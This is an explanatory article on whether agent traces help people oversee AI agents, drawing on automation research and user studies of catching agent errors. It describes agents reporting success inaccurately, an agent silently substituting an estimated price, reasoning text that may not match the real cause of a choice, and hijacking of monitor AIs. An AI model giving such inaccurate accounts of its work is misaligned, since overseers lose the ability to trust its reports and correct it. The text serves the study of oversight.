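# Live agent traces: whether watching an AI agent's steps helps people understand and correct it

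## What an agent trace contains and who writes each part

An AI agent is a system built around a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a file system or a program that runs code. People use agents to repair software, compare prices, fill in forms and write reports, and they often do something else while the agent works. Most agent products show some of the work as it happens. The user may see a plan, a growing list of steps, a picture of the browser the agent is operating, and a final message about what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) calls this information a trace. In a slightly wider sense, a trace also includes anything the software stores about the run but doesn't display.

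Companies provide traces so that someone who has handed a task to an agent can follow it and step in when it goes wrong. The evidence on whether traces help with this is hard to interpret without knowing what a trace contains. Part of a trace is a record of events that software logs as they happen. Much of the rest is the model's own account of its work, and many interfaces show the two together.

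### The loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in software that Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* calls the harness. (Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent.) The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model's reply can contain prose, a tool call or both. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and specifies what to do with it, such as which command to run or which address to open. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which writes again.

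Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a guide for developers, describes a session in which a user asks the model to fix a file that is failing its tests. The model requests a test run, which returns three failures. It reads two files, edits one of them, and runs the tests again, and all three pass. It then writes a reply with no tool call, saying that it has fixed the bug and that the tests pass.

A reply without a tool call ends the loop, so in a basic run like this one the model decides when the work is finished. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* says the run stops when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more information. The agent then "hands back something it believes works". In the repair session, the user has a good check on that belief because the test results came from the test program, not the model, but many everyday tasks have nothing like a test program.

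### One booking, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a museum visit for two adults and a child on the morning of Saturday 12 June, and to put the visit in the calendar. An observer who could see everything would describe the run like this:

1. The agent searches the web for the museum's tickets and gets ten links.
2. It opens the first link, a ticket reseller, which has no places left on Saturday.
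3. It opens the museum's own ticket page, which offers Saturday entry at 9:30, 10:30 and 11:30.
4. It selects Saturday 12 June at 10:30.
5. It sets the numbers to two adults and one child. The page reloads, and the date falls back to Friday 11 June, the earliest day with room. The time stays at 10:30.
6. It enters the user's name and email address.
7. It presses the button that confirms the booking. A confirmation page appears with a reference number and, in small type, Friday's date.
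8. It creates a calendar entry for Saturday 12 June at 10:30.

Step five contains a silent error, a mistake that triggers no warning, failed test or other alarm. Every tool call succeeds, but the family will arrive at the museum a day late. Each layer of the trace records a different part of what happened.

| Layer | What produces it | What it holds in this run |
|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | The model, before it acts | Find the ticket page, pick a Saturday morning slot, book three tickets, add the visit to the calendar |
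| Running commentary | The model, between tool calls | After step five: the date, time and tickets are set, and the contact details come next |
| Reasoning text (chain of thought) | The model, before it answers or acts | Some working on which slot to take; after step five, a remark that the date is already settled |
| Reasoning summary | Often a second model | One line about choosing a slot and completing the form |
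| Action log | The harness, as it runs each tool | Eight tool calls and their results, including page text from step five with Friday's date in it |
| Screenshots or live view | Software that captures the browser | The calendar on the ticket page, with Friday highlighted from step five on |
| Self-report | The model, at the end | The visit is booked for Saturday 12 June at 10:30 and is in the calendar |

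The plan, the commentary and the self-report all give Saturday as the day the family is going. Their agreement may reassure a reader, but it is very weak evidence, because one model wrote all three and carried the same mistake from each to the next. Friday appears only in the material that software captured. The recorded layers are given special weight below because they are the only part of the trace that can contradict what the model wrote.

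Action logs are also incomplete because they list what the harness did, and the effect on the world can be different. A log entry showing that the agent set the child tickets to one would be accurate but of no use to this family. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw a similar problem when they watched people use Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that operates a browser. One participant had the agent add side dishes to a pizza order. The participant believed the log, which listed three items as added, but the cart in the browser held two.

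Screenshots can also be mistimed, blank or missing. Magentic-UI takes them at regular intervals, and for a later study the researchers had to manually replace any taken before the page loaded. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that the last screenshot of a run is occasionally blank even when the agent has completed the task. An earlier OpenAI product, now retired, took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser, in order to protect passwords, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. An action can also be missing from a log because the agent was not programmed to record it properly. Microsoft advises users who cannot find an action in its activity display to ask the agent's developer whether the agent logs it correctly.

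The model doing the task may not have written the reasoning or commentary shown on the screen. The October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Extended thinking* says that a different model writes the reasoning summary and that the model doing the thinking never sees it. Running commentary may also be summarised. A developer's forum post, *Fable 5 as an agent*, quotes the user guide for Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, as saying that Bedrock's servers summarise whatever Claude Fable 5 writes between tool calls. The post concludes that only the text ending a turn is sure to arrive word for word. If that is right, a line such as "let me check the date" may be a paraphrase.

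Asking for "the full log" without saying which part doesn't help either. Claude Code saves each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's computer. Willison's *A new way to extract detailed transcripts from Claude Code* offers a program that turns these files into readable web pages, and a sample session fills twelve of them. Such a file is the most complete record most users will ever get, but it mixes the model's prose with the harness's records. Only the tool calls and their results are independent evidence of what happened.

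### Dashboards and exploration logs

Two further kinds of display rearrange this material. A progress dashboard condenses the state of one or more runs into a few fields. Microsoft's version, in its workplace chat program Teams, shows each session's title, the event that triggered it, the last action, an AI-written summary and a status (Running, Completed or Failed), with an optional field for the agent's "thought process". Anthropic (2026) added a smaller version to Claude Code, a tab that lists the helper agents currently at work. Dashboards suit someone who oversees many runs and mainly needs to know which one has stalled.

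Such a dashboard would show the museum run as Completed. This is accurate because the status describes the loop, which ended normally, but a reader could easily mistake it for the status of the booking.

An exploration log lists the routes an agent tried, including dead ends. In the museum example, it would show that the reseller had nothing on Saturday and that the agent took the middle one of the museum's three morning slots. The self-report includes none of this. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked to see what the agent had looked for but not found, and which alternatives it had passed over. In one of the studies' tasks, the agent had to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six of twelve completed runs, it could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Readers can't tell this from the final figure, and a log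 entry reading "youth price not found" would change how much they relied on it.

### What current products display

Claude Code shows everyone a condensed view by default, and pressing Ctrl+O shows fuller output. Boris Cherny, who works on the product, explained this on the forum Hacker News in about February 2026, posting as bcherny, in reply to a user who missed seeing the actual files. Qwen Code's *Compact Mode Design*, a competitor's analysis of such displays, describes one line per tool call in the condensed view and all tool output and thinking after the keypress. An optional "focus view", added in spring 2026, shows only the user's last request, a one-line summary of tool use and the final response. For the museum booking, the user would see the self-report and almost nothing to check it against.

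Anthropic's *Interactive mode* describes an experimental feature called "You should know". A second agent rereads the conversation from time to time, including tool results, and shows the user a short note if a result looks wrong. This agent could in principle catch the museum error, since the page text from step five includes Friday's date. The feature is off by default, and a model writes its notes too.

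Anthropic withholds more of the reasoning text than of any other part of a trace. On Claude 5 and later models, it omits the thinking text by default and gives developers a summary if they opt in. The reasoning itself arrives in encrypted blocks. Anthropic's support pages explain that developers send these blocks back with each new request so that the model has its context.

OpenAI has two main agents, Codex for software and ChatGPT Work for longer general tasks. According to OpenAI's *Codex app features* (June 2026), the Codex desktop app has a sidebar that can show the plan, sources, generated files and a task summary during a run. Another pane compares the old and new code line by line. Version-control software produces this comparison, so it belongs with the recorded layers. Displays can differ even between two apps for the same agent. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *How do I show the live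 Codex task-progress view*, a user describes a panel in the standalone app that shows elapsed time, current activity and running commands, and asks where to find it in the newer app that combines Codex with ChatGPT.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, users of ChatGPT Work can review progress, change direction and approve important actions. Web tasks may run in a remote browser that keeps running after the user leaves the conversation, while the desktop app's built-in browser lets the user follow the page live. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning text, but developers can request a summary, according to an April 2026 copy of its developer guide.

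Some of the most dependable records go to someone other than the person who set the task. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes log files that cannot be altered and that cover what triggered an agent and which connected services it used. Eligible business customers can use these logs for audits. Ordinary users of Dots, the personal agent that OpenAI launched in September 2026, get a plainer record. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, found a "Recent Activity" list and a single long conversation, which the app's search function did not cover.

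### Seeing, correcting and explaining

People arguing about traces often confuse three questions with separate answers: whether people can see what the agent did, whether they can correct it, and whether the display shows why the model did it.

An agent's work is *legible* when a user can tell correctly what it did. The museum self-report is short and clear, but it doesn't make the agent's work legible because it misleads the user about what happened. The user could find out what happened from the screenshots of the same run by opening the right one and looking at the date.

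Work is *correctable* when a user can stop, change or undo it in time to matter. Suppose the museum accepts changes for one hour after a booking. A user who goes through the screenshots that evening will understand what went wrong but be unable to fix it. Software for undoing an agent's work does not help much here. Claude Code copies each file before editing it and can restore the copy, but Anthropic notes that it cannot undo actions on remote systems, and the museum's booking system is remote.

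OpenAI designed its remote browser to ask for confirmation before steps that are hard to undo, and its help page tells users to check the date and other details then. If an agent paused like this before step seven, the user could prevent the mistake with one click. But if the model wrote the confirmation request and gave the date as Saturday, the user would have no reason to refuse.

It is harder to tell why the model acted, as the choice of time slot shows. The user asked only for the morning, and the agent chose 10:30 over 9:30 and 11:30. The agent might write in its reasoning text that 10:30 leaves a family with a small child enough time to travel. That may have been the reason, or the museum's page may have marked 10:30 as its most popular slot and the model would have taken whichever slot had that label. Reasoning text is *faithful* if it reports the factors that actually produced the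 choice. A user can't tell from the action log or the screenshots whether this text is faithful, because they would look the same either way. The user could know exactly what the agent booked, have time to change it, and still be wrong about why it chose that slot. This hardly matters for one museum visit, but it would matter if an agent booked travel for a whole company and always took the option a website promoted, particularly if it gave a sensible reason every time.

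## Why a visible trace should help, and the theory that predicts trouble

The trace of the museum booking contained the correct date, Friday. Whether that would have helped the family depends on a chain of conditions, all of which have to hold:

1. The error leaves a mark in the trace.
2. The display shows the mark.
3. The user looks at it.
4. The user recognises it as a mistake.
5. The user can act in time.

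Any one of these can fail while the others hold. If the museum sold a cheaper family ticket that the agent never searched for, the trace would not show the missed saving. Claude Code's focus view would hide Friday's date behind a one-line summary. A user could look at the screenshot and not notice the date. A user who noticed it that evening would be too late to change the booking.

### A worked example with invented numbers

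The probabilities below are made up. Each is the chance that a condition holds when the ones above it have held.

| Condition | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| The error leaves a mark | 90% |
| The display shows it | 80% |
| The user looks | 60% |
| The user recognises it | 70% |
| The user can act in time | 80% |

These probabilities multiply to about 24%, so the user corrects roughly one error in four, even though every condition is more likely to hold than not. A display that never hid a mark would raise the figure only to 30%, while a user who always looked would raise it to 40%. To correct nine errors in ten, each condition would have to hold about 98% of the time.

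Multiplying the figures works as long as each one is conditional on the earlier ones. In practice, researchers tend to measure one link at a time, with different people and tasks, so multiplying their results means assuming that the links are independent. That can be misleading. Suppose half of an agent's errors are loud, such as a failed test in red, and half are silent, with no warning. Users look into every loud error and recognise it. They look into only 20% of the silent ones, but would recognise 40% if they looked at them all. Averaged over all errors, the figures for looking and recognising are still 60% and 70%. But the true correction rate is now 31%, higher than the simple calculation gives, even though the rate for silent errors is under 5%, far below that estimate.

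Strengthening one link can also weaken another. A display that shows more is more likely to include the mark, but makes it harder to find. Reading carefully leaves less time to act. The chain leaves out the case where a user misreads a trace and changes a booking that was right.

### The case for showing the work

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI paper (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), lists the legibility of agent activity among the practices that would make agents safe and accountable. This includes the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. The paper argues that a user who knows what an agent is doing can more easily notice trouble and step in, during the run or afterwards. The reasoning might reveal that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal, and a full record of its exchanges with tools might expose an outsider who is trying to manipulate it. Policy proposals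 for activity logs and agent identifiers largely share this argument.

They also recommend a ledger of actions. Asking for approval slows an agent down, while a ledger covers many more actions with little slowdown. But they want any action that users can review only afterwards to be easier to reverse. By that rule, the museum booking should probably have needed approval, because the family can change it for only an hour.

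Much of the case against visible traces comes from the same paper. An agent's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its decision, so reading it can give a false sense of security. An agent may also produce thousands of words per action, and if asked later to justify what it did, it is likely to invent a reason. Users who must approve many actions have little time for each and may start approving them without checking. Shavit and colleagues suggest having a second AI read the logs for people who are too busy, but a malicious instruction that hijacks the agent could also hijack the second AI.

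Older research explains what this information is meant to achieve. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed studies of automated systems ranging from autopilots to paper mills. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They want this trust to be *calibrated*, meaning that it matches what the system can do. Otherwise, people rely on a system when they shouldn't or reject one that would help. People calibrate their trust using information about the system's *performance* (what it does and how reliably), *process* (how it works) and *purpose* (why its designers built it). Lee and See advise designers, among other things, to show past performance and to reveal intermediate results in a form that operators can understand.

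Agent traces follow only some of this advice. They show the agent's process in detail, but a trace covers only one run, so the family can't tell from it how often the agent gets dates wrong on ticket sites. Lee and See also value trust that varies by function. It could be reasonable to trust an agent to search but not to fill in forms that reload, and a record of past failures by type of step would support that judgement better than another screenshot.

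They also warn that making information available does not ensure appropriate trust, because people respond to how a display looks. In one study they cite, pilots were more inclined to follow a system's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. A live view of a browser filling in a form is similarly concrete, and it may well make users trust a booking even if the date is wrong.

### What research on automation predicts

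*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes process plants and flight decks where a computer ran the routine work and a human operator watched it, ready to take over. The central irony is that automation removes the practice operators need to take over well. Skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. The operator also has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than average. Operators also need a picture of the plant's current state, which takes time to build. Those who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it.

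Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Operators stop checking a system that has long worked well. Making them keep a log doesn't fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Two other points in the paper apply closely to agents. An operator can check a computer's decisions in detail only if the computer makes them using methods and at a speed that a person can follow. Automatic control can also hide a failure by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control. The agent that couldn't find the aquarium's youth price and used an estimate without saying so did something similar.

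Lee and See review later experiments that tested complacency directly. People whose only task was to monitor an automated system detected almost all of its failures. They detected fewer when the automation was highly reliable and they had other tasks to do at the same time. Researchers found the same with experienced pilots, and again when faults were infrequent. In a flight simulation, handing the monitoring back to participants for ten minutes substantially improved their later detection of failures. Outside the laboratory, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

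All this concerns the chance that the user looks at the trace, which falls as the agent gets better. Looking less can be reasonable. Lee and See mention the view that operators who seldom check a reliable system are sensibly weighing the effort of checking against the odds of a failure. To extend the invented numbers, suppose an agent errs on 10% of tasks and the user corrects 24% of those errors, leaving about 7.6% of tasks wrong. If the error rate halves and the user looks only 20% of the time instead of 60%, about 4.6% of tasks are left wrong, so the user is better off despite correcting a much smaller share of the errors. Complacency does more damage when the few remaining errors are serious.

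Agents also differ from industrial plants, which weakens the prediction. Users can read a stored trace when they have time, so the half-hour limit on attention matters more for live views. Loss of skill is a more serious worry for a programmer whose agent writes all the code than for someone whose agent does simple tasks such as reading dates.

### What studies of AI explanations found before agents

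Before AI agents became widespread, most experiments on AI explanations studied single recommendations, in which the AI proposes an answer, sometimes with an explanation, and the person decides. The recurring concern was *overreliance*, which means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested 1,626 people on beer reviews, book reviews and questions from a law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so that each had a chance to catch the other's mistakes. When judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, people alone got 82% right and the AI alone got 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence got 89%. Also highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI made no significant difference, with people getting 88%.

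Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's top choice improved performance when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong, which the averages don't show. On the book reviews, however, the explanation improved performance by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people found those mistakes easy to spot on their own.

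If people accept explanations without thinking, a design could try to make them think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this idea with 199 participants, who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a pictured meal. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first. These interventions, called *cognitive forcing functions*, reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation at once, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than those who don't.

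*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, measured in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference. The results depended heavily on the relative ability of the person and the AI. In one experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another with the same design, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. If so, whether users recognise an error in a trace depends heavily on how well they could have done the work themselves, and people who delegate a task because they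 can't do it are less likely to catch the agent's mistakes.

In a newer analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents collect 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. As before, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). Unlike in the earlier analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as exploratory, since experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways and the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. A gain over people alone also doesn't show that people caught more of the AI's mistakes, because when the AI is better than the person, an explanation that persuades people to accept everything will raise their scores too.

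How far the explanation studies apply to agents depends on the layer of the trace. Reasoning text and commentary resemble the explanations in those studies because they also give the reader reasons to agree. Action logs and screenshots can show facts that contradict the agent's own account, such as a page showing Friday when the user asked for Saturday, so the studies are weak evidence about them.

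### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) combines both bodies of research to argue that an agent's user has to pursue their own goal and judge the agent's steps at the same time, while plans, tool calls and reasoning arrive faster than anyone can review them. Constant requests for approval cause "approval fatigue". Users drift into passive watching and lose *situation awareness*, their grasp of what is going on. Over time, they also lose skill at the task itself, which leaves them least able to step in when it matters most.

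Finally, developers use people's approvals to train models and evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever reads fluently, training could reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next round of approvals even more careless.

The complacency experiments are good evidence that people often oversee automation badly. There is less evidence that overseeing agents makes people worse at it over time. Poor oversight can occur without any loss of skill, as when a user misses Friday's date on the first errand. To support the claim of decline, Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into other uses of AI, including brain recordings of people who wrote essays with a language model, and on developers' accounts of tedium and distance from their code. They describe the brain recordings as initial evidence. To settle the question, someone would have to follow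 the same overseers for months and count how many errors they catch. The training loop is also a conjecture, and the paper calls it "potential". It depends on developers taking approval as proof of good work, and they could weaken it by checking approved work independently.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise in the middle of a plan. They partly accept the objection that better tools and transparency will solve the problem, but argue that explanations require the same capacities that agent use weakens, and that no interface can fix long shifts or an overseer's lack of expertise. They are right about the shifts and the expertise. Their point about explanations is weaker, because a display can also demand less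 of its reader, for example by showing the requested date next to the date on the confirmation page, which anyone could use.

Several of their own remedies are in fact better tools. The list has six groups:

| Group | Examples | Condition it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own view first; the agent stops until they verify a consequential step | Looking, recognising, acting in time |
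| Decision design | Related actions arrive as one batch; software checks whatever needs no judgement | Showing the mark, looking |
| Behavioural monitoring | Software tracks whether review time falls while approvals hold steady; employers plant known errors | Looking |
| Training and exercises | People regularly do the task without AI | Recognising |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotations and shifts | Looking |
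| Role design | Overseers know the task and gain nothing from approving | Looking, recognising |

Some of these ideas have more support than others. Buçinca and colleagues provide direct support for friction, but warn that people dislike it. Two of the monitoring ideas are new proposals: tracking whether users ask for more information when the stakes rise, and tracking whether an agent's style changes as its users tire. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of paying attention. There is an older objection to planted errors. Bainbridge considered artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, but rejected the idea because operators would stop trusting the system. Telling overseers that some errors are planted might help, but they could then mistake a real error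 for a planted one.

The list also includes nothing to make an agent's actions easier to undo, which Shavit and colleagues had asked for in 2023. Much of it also needs an employer to carry it out. A family booking museum tickets has no shifts to rotate and no one to audit its approvals, so it depends on safeguards built in by the agent's developer, such as a pause before the booking that shows the date from the museum's own page.

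## Experiments on finding errors in an agent's finished work

The most direct way to test whether a trace helps people catch mistakes is to show them finished runs, some with wrong results, and count the mistakes they find. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did this in two experiments with Magentic-UI, after an earlier study in which people used the agent on several tasks at once. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents.

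Magentic-UI shows a text trace on one side of the screen and the agent's browser on the other. The trace lists the request, the steps of the plan and a description of each action, and users can collapse a step into a short summary. The browser view is live during the run and becomes a series of screenshots afterwards. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. When the agent finishes, a final answer appears and the session gets a green check mark. According to the paper that introduced the system, *Magentic-UI* (2025), the mark means that an answer is ready for the user to review. A busy user could easily take it to mean that the answer is right.

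### The aquarium tickets

Participants in the first study ran three tasks at the same time: the pizza order and aquarium calculation mentioned earlier, and a list of every tuna appetizer on a recipe site. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again, so a wrong final result was a failure of both the person and the agent. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations.

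The aquarium task needs only simple arithmetic. A family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, plans four visits in one year. The saving is the cost of four days' tickets minus the cost of annual passes, so it depends on the youth price. The agent guessed that price in six runs. If the guess were $5 too low, the answer would be off by $20 even if every later step of the calculation were correct.

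Only three of the six affected participants noticed the guess, and none of them got the right answer. Many participants reviewed the final result and opened the trace only if something looked odd. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it can miss a wrong sum of money that looks plausible, and the agent's closing message mentions only some of what it did.

The agent also made choices that the researchers did not count as errors. Of the three participants who noticed that ticket prices varied by day, one wanted the average price, one the highest price, and one weekend prices only. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay less. Two participants found out, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to provide them.

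People did not always act on the problems they noticed. One participant saw that the agent was not using the official website, which seemed to defeat the point of the task, but decided to trust it anyway. Another saw that the recipe list had only five of the six relevant recipes and considered that good enough. The second decision seems reasonable, since the participant was the one who wanted the recipes.

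### Why a sensible process misled people

Participants found the ordinary trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays and tested them on finished runs. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. The second was a short text with underlined claims that linked to supporting screenshots. The third listed the requirements for a correct answer, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, for example, that a family buying a museum membership wanted no guest passes. The full trace was available beside each display. Participants said whether the answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to judge from the information given.

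| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the process had seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." They were comparing the agent's steps with the ones they would have taken themselves, which is a good way to catch a bad plan. One participant caught an error this way, noticing that the agent was supposed to find hikes recommended by parents but never checked whether the reviewers had children.

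The same comparison is almost useless when the agent carries out a good plan badly. A flowchart of the museum booking would show the agent finding the ticket page, choosing Saturday morning, adding three tickets and confirming. It would look the same whether or not the date stayed on Saturday, so it gives the reader no reason to believe that it did. A list of requirements at least prompts the reader to check whether the final booking is for Saturday.

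Supporting evidence also reassured people too much. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because the display showed evidence for every criterion they could think of. Participants did not always open every screenshot when several supported a claim.

The percentages are weak evidence about which display is best, because each display had its own questions. People using the flowchart judged answers about hikes in Yellowstone and files on the dog genome, while people using the requirements list judged answers about gyms, which may have been easier to judge. Each figure for wrong answers also rests on only about 23 judgements, so 39% and 65% are 9 and 15 correct judgements. The scoring also differed, because "Insufficient information" counted as correct for both of the wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other displays.

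On average, participants liked the full trace least of the four displays, but the eight who were asked which would best help them check an answer ranked it first. A full trace includes the line where the agent guesses a price, but readers have to find it among dozens of others. A summary is readable, but whoever writes it has to decide what to leave out without knowing where the error is. Even with the requirements list, people went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations, because they had lost track of how the agent had reached its answer. The researchers decided to keep all the detail and make it easier to navigate.

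### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

The researchers' final design combined the requirements list with the full trace. Each requirement had a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking an icon beside it opened the relevant text or a highlighted part of a screenshot. Twelve new participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new design for four and the ordinary trace for four. This time the researchers balanced the tasks between the two displays. Participants had about five minutes per task and could look things up in a browser.

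Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly (73%) with the ordinary trace and 37 of 48 (77%) with the new design. The counts below were calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published.

| | Ordinary trace | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
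| Average confidence when catching an error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Average confidence when missing an error | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |

People caught the same number of errors with the new design as with the ordinary trace. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people rejected with the ordinary trace but accepted with the new design.

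The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who missed an error rated their confidence at 3.6, compared with 5.0 for people who correctly accepted an answer. That doubt is useful because an uneasy user might look again or avoid relying on the answer for anything important. With the new design, the ratings were 4.8 and 4.7, so confidence no longer indicated which accepted answers were wrong.

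With so few participants, these differences are uncertain. The researchers measured them in standard deviations, using Hedges' g, as Vaccaro and colleagues also did. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For accuracy, g was 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the data are compatible with anything from moderate harm to a large benefit. For time spent catching an error, g was −0.65, but the interval again included zero (−1.54 to 0.12).

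Confidence in missed errors showed the largest effect, 0.85, but its interval barely excluded zero (0.01 to 1.88). The interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 22 missed errors as independent. They came from at most twelve people, and some people are more confident than others.

The researchers added the check marks by hand, along with the requirements, assumptions and highlights, and based them all on the agent's version of events. If the agent wrongly reported in the trace that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark. For the museum booking, "Saturday 12 June" would have got one because the agent treated its choice as a Saturday. The researchers suspect that these marks contributed to the false confidence.

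This choice was defensible, since a model that builds such a list from a trace could well repeat the trace's mistakes. But the experiment therefore tested a tidier presentation of the agent's conclusions. It did not test whether people would catch more errors with a list that compared each requirement with the recorded page.

Software might also struggle to pick out what a user should check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, used records of real programming sessions in which a user had objected to one of the agent's decisions. They removed the objection and everything after it, then asked eight models to identify the decision that needed checking. No model scored above 0.52 out of 1, even when the researchers organised the evidence first. A real product might therefore point users to the wrong places more often than the handmade version did.

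### Defects that pass the tests

Unlike the aquarium visitors, programmers can run tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when code passes its tests but is still wrong. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with an agent to write the code. Two of the agent's solutions were correct, two had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and two had a silent defect that broke a stated requirement but passed the check. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

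Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up each gym member's charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled payments, but it ignored refunds too. If a member paid $50 and then got a $50 refund, the code would give a total of $50 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled payment would not necessarily reveal the error. To find it, the participant had to think of testing a refund or spot the mistake in the code.

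Almost everyone did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but much of it could not have exposed the defect.

| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
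| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Tested for the defect, recognised it and fixed it | 26 |
| Fixed it by another route, such as reading the code | 2 |

Participants had evidence of the defect on the screen in only nine of the 43 failures. In the other 34, they went wrong earlier, when deciding what to test. This matters for the design of traces because a display can show people evidence, but it cannot easily make them suspect a defect and run the test that would reveal it.

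Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. This fits the suggestion by Vaccaro and colleagues that people who are good at a task know better when to overrule an AI. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed, and a larger share of the time on fixed defects passed without any typing. They may have been reading or thinking, which an activity log would record as inactivity.

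The overall success rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed the refund defect in 9 of 12 cases, but fixed the defect that merged back-to-back gym classes in only 1 of 12. Their average confidence hardly varied between tasks, so they had little sense of which ones they had failed.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They made extra checks about as often as before but recognised more of the defects. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since everyone had already done three similar tasks.

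A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with a failed check, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct solution came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. An exact test gave p = 0.046, and the difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty. But only six people had a correct solution in between, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Across the whole experiment, people fixed about four in ten silent defects whether or not the visible failure came first in the round.

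These results all come from code review. Participants saw the requirements, the code and the agent's messages, and they could run examples and question the agent. They did not have a full trace with a plan, a list of actions and screenshots, so the experiment didn't test whether one would help. A trace might have added little for the refund defect, because a log of the agent's edits would contain the same faulty line as the finished code.

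### Evidence that users can operate

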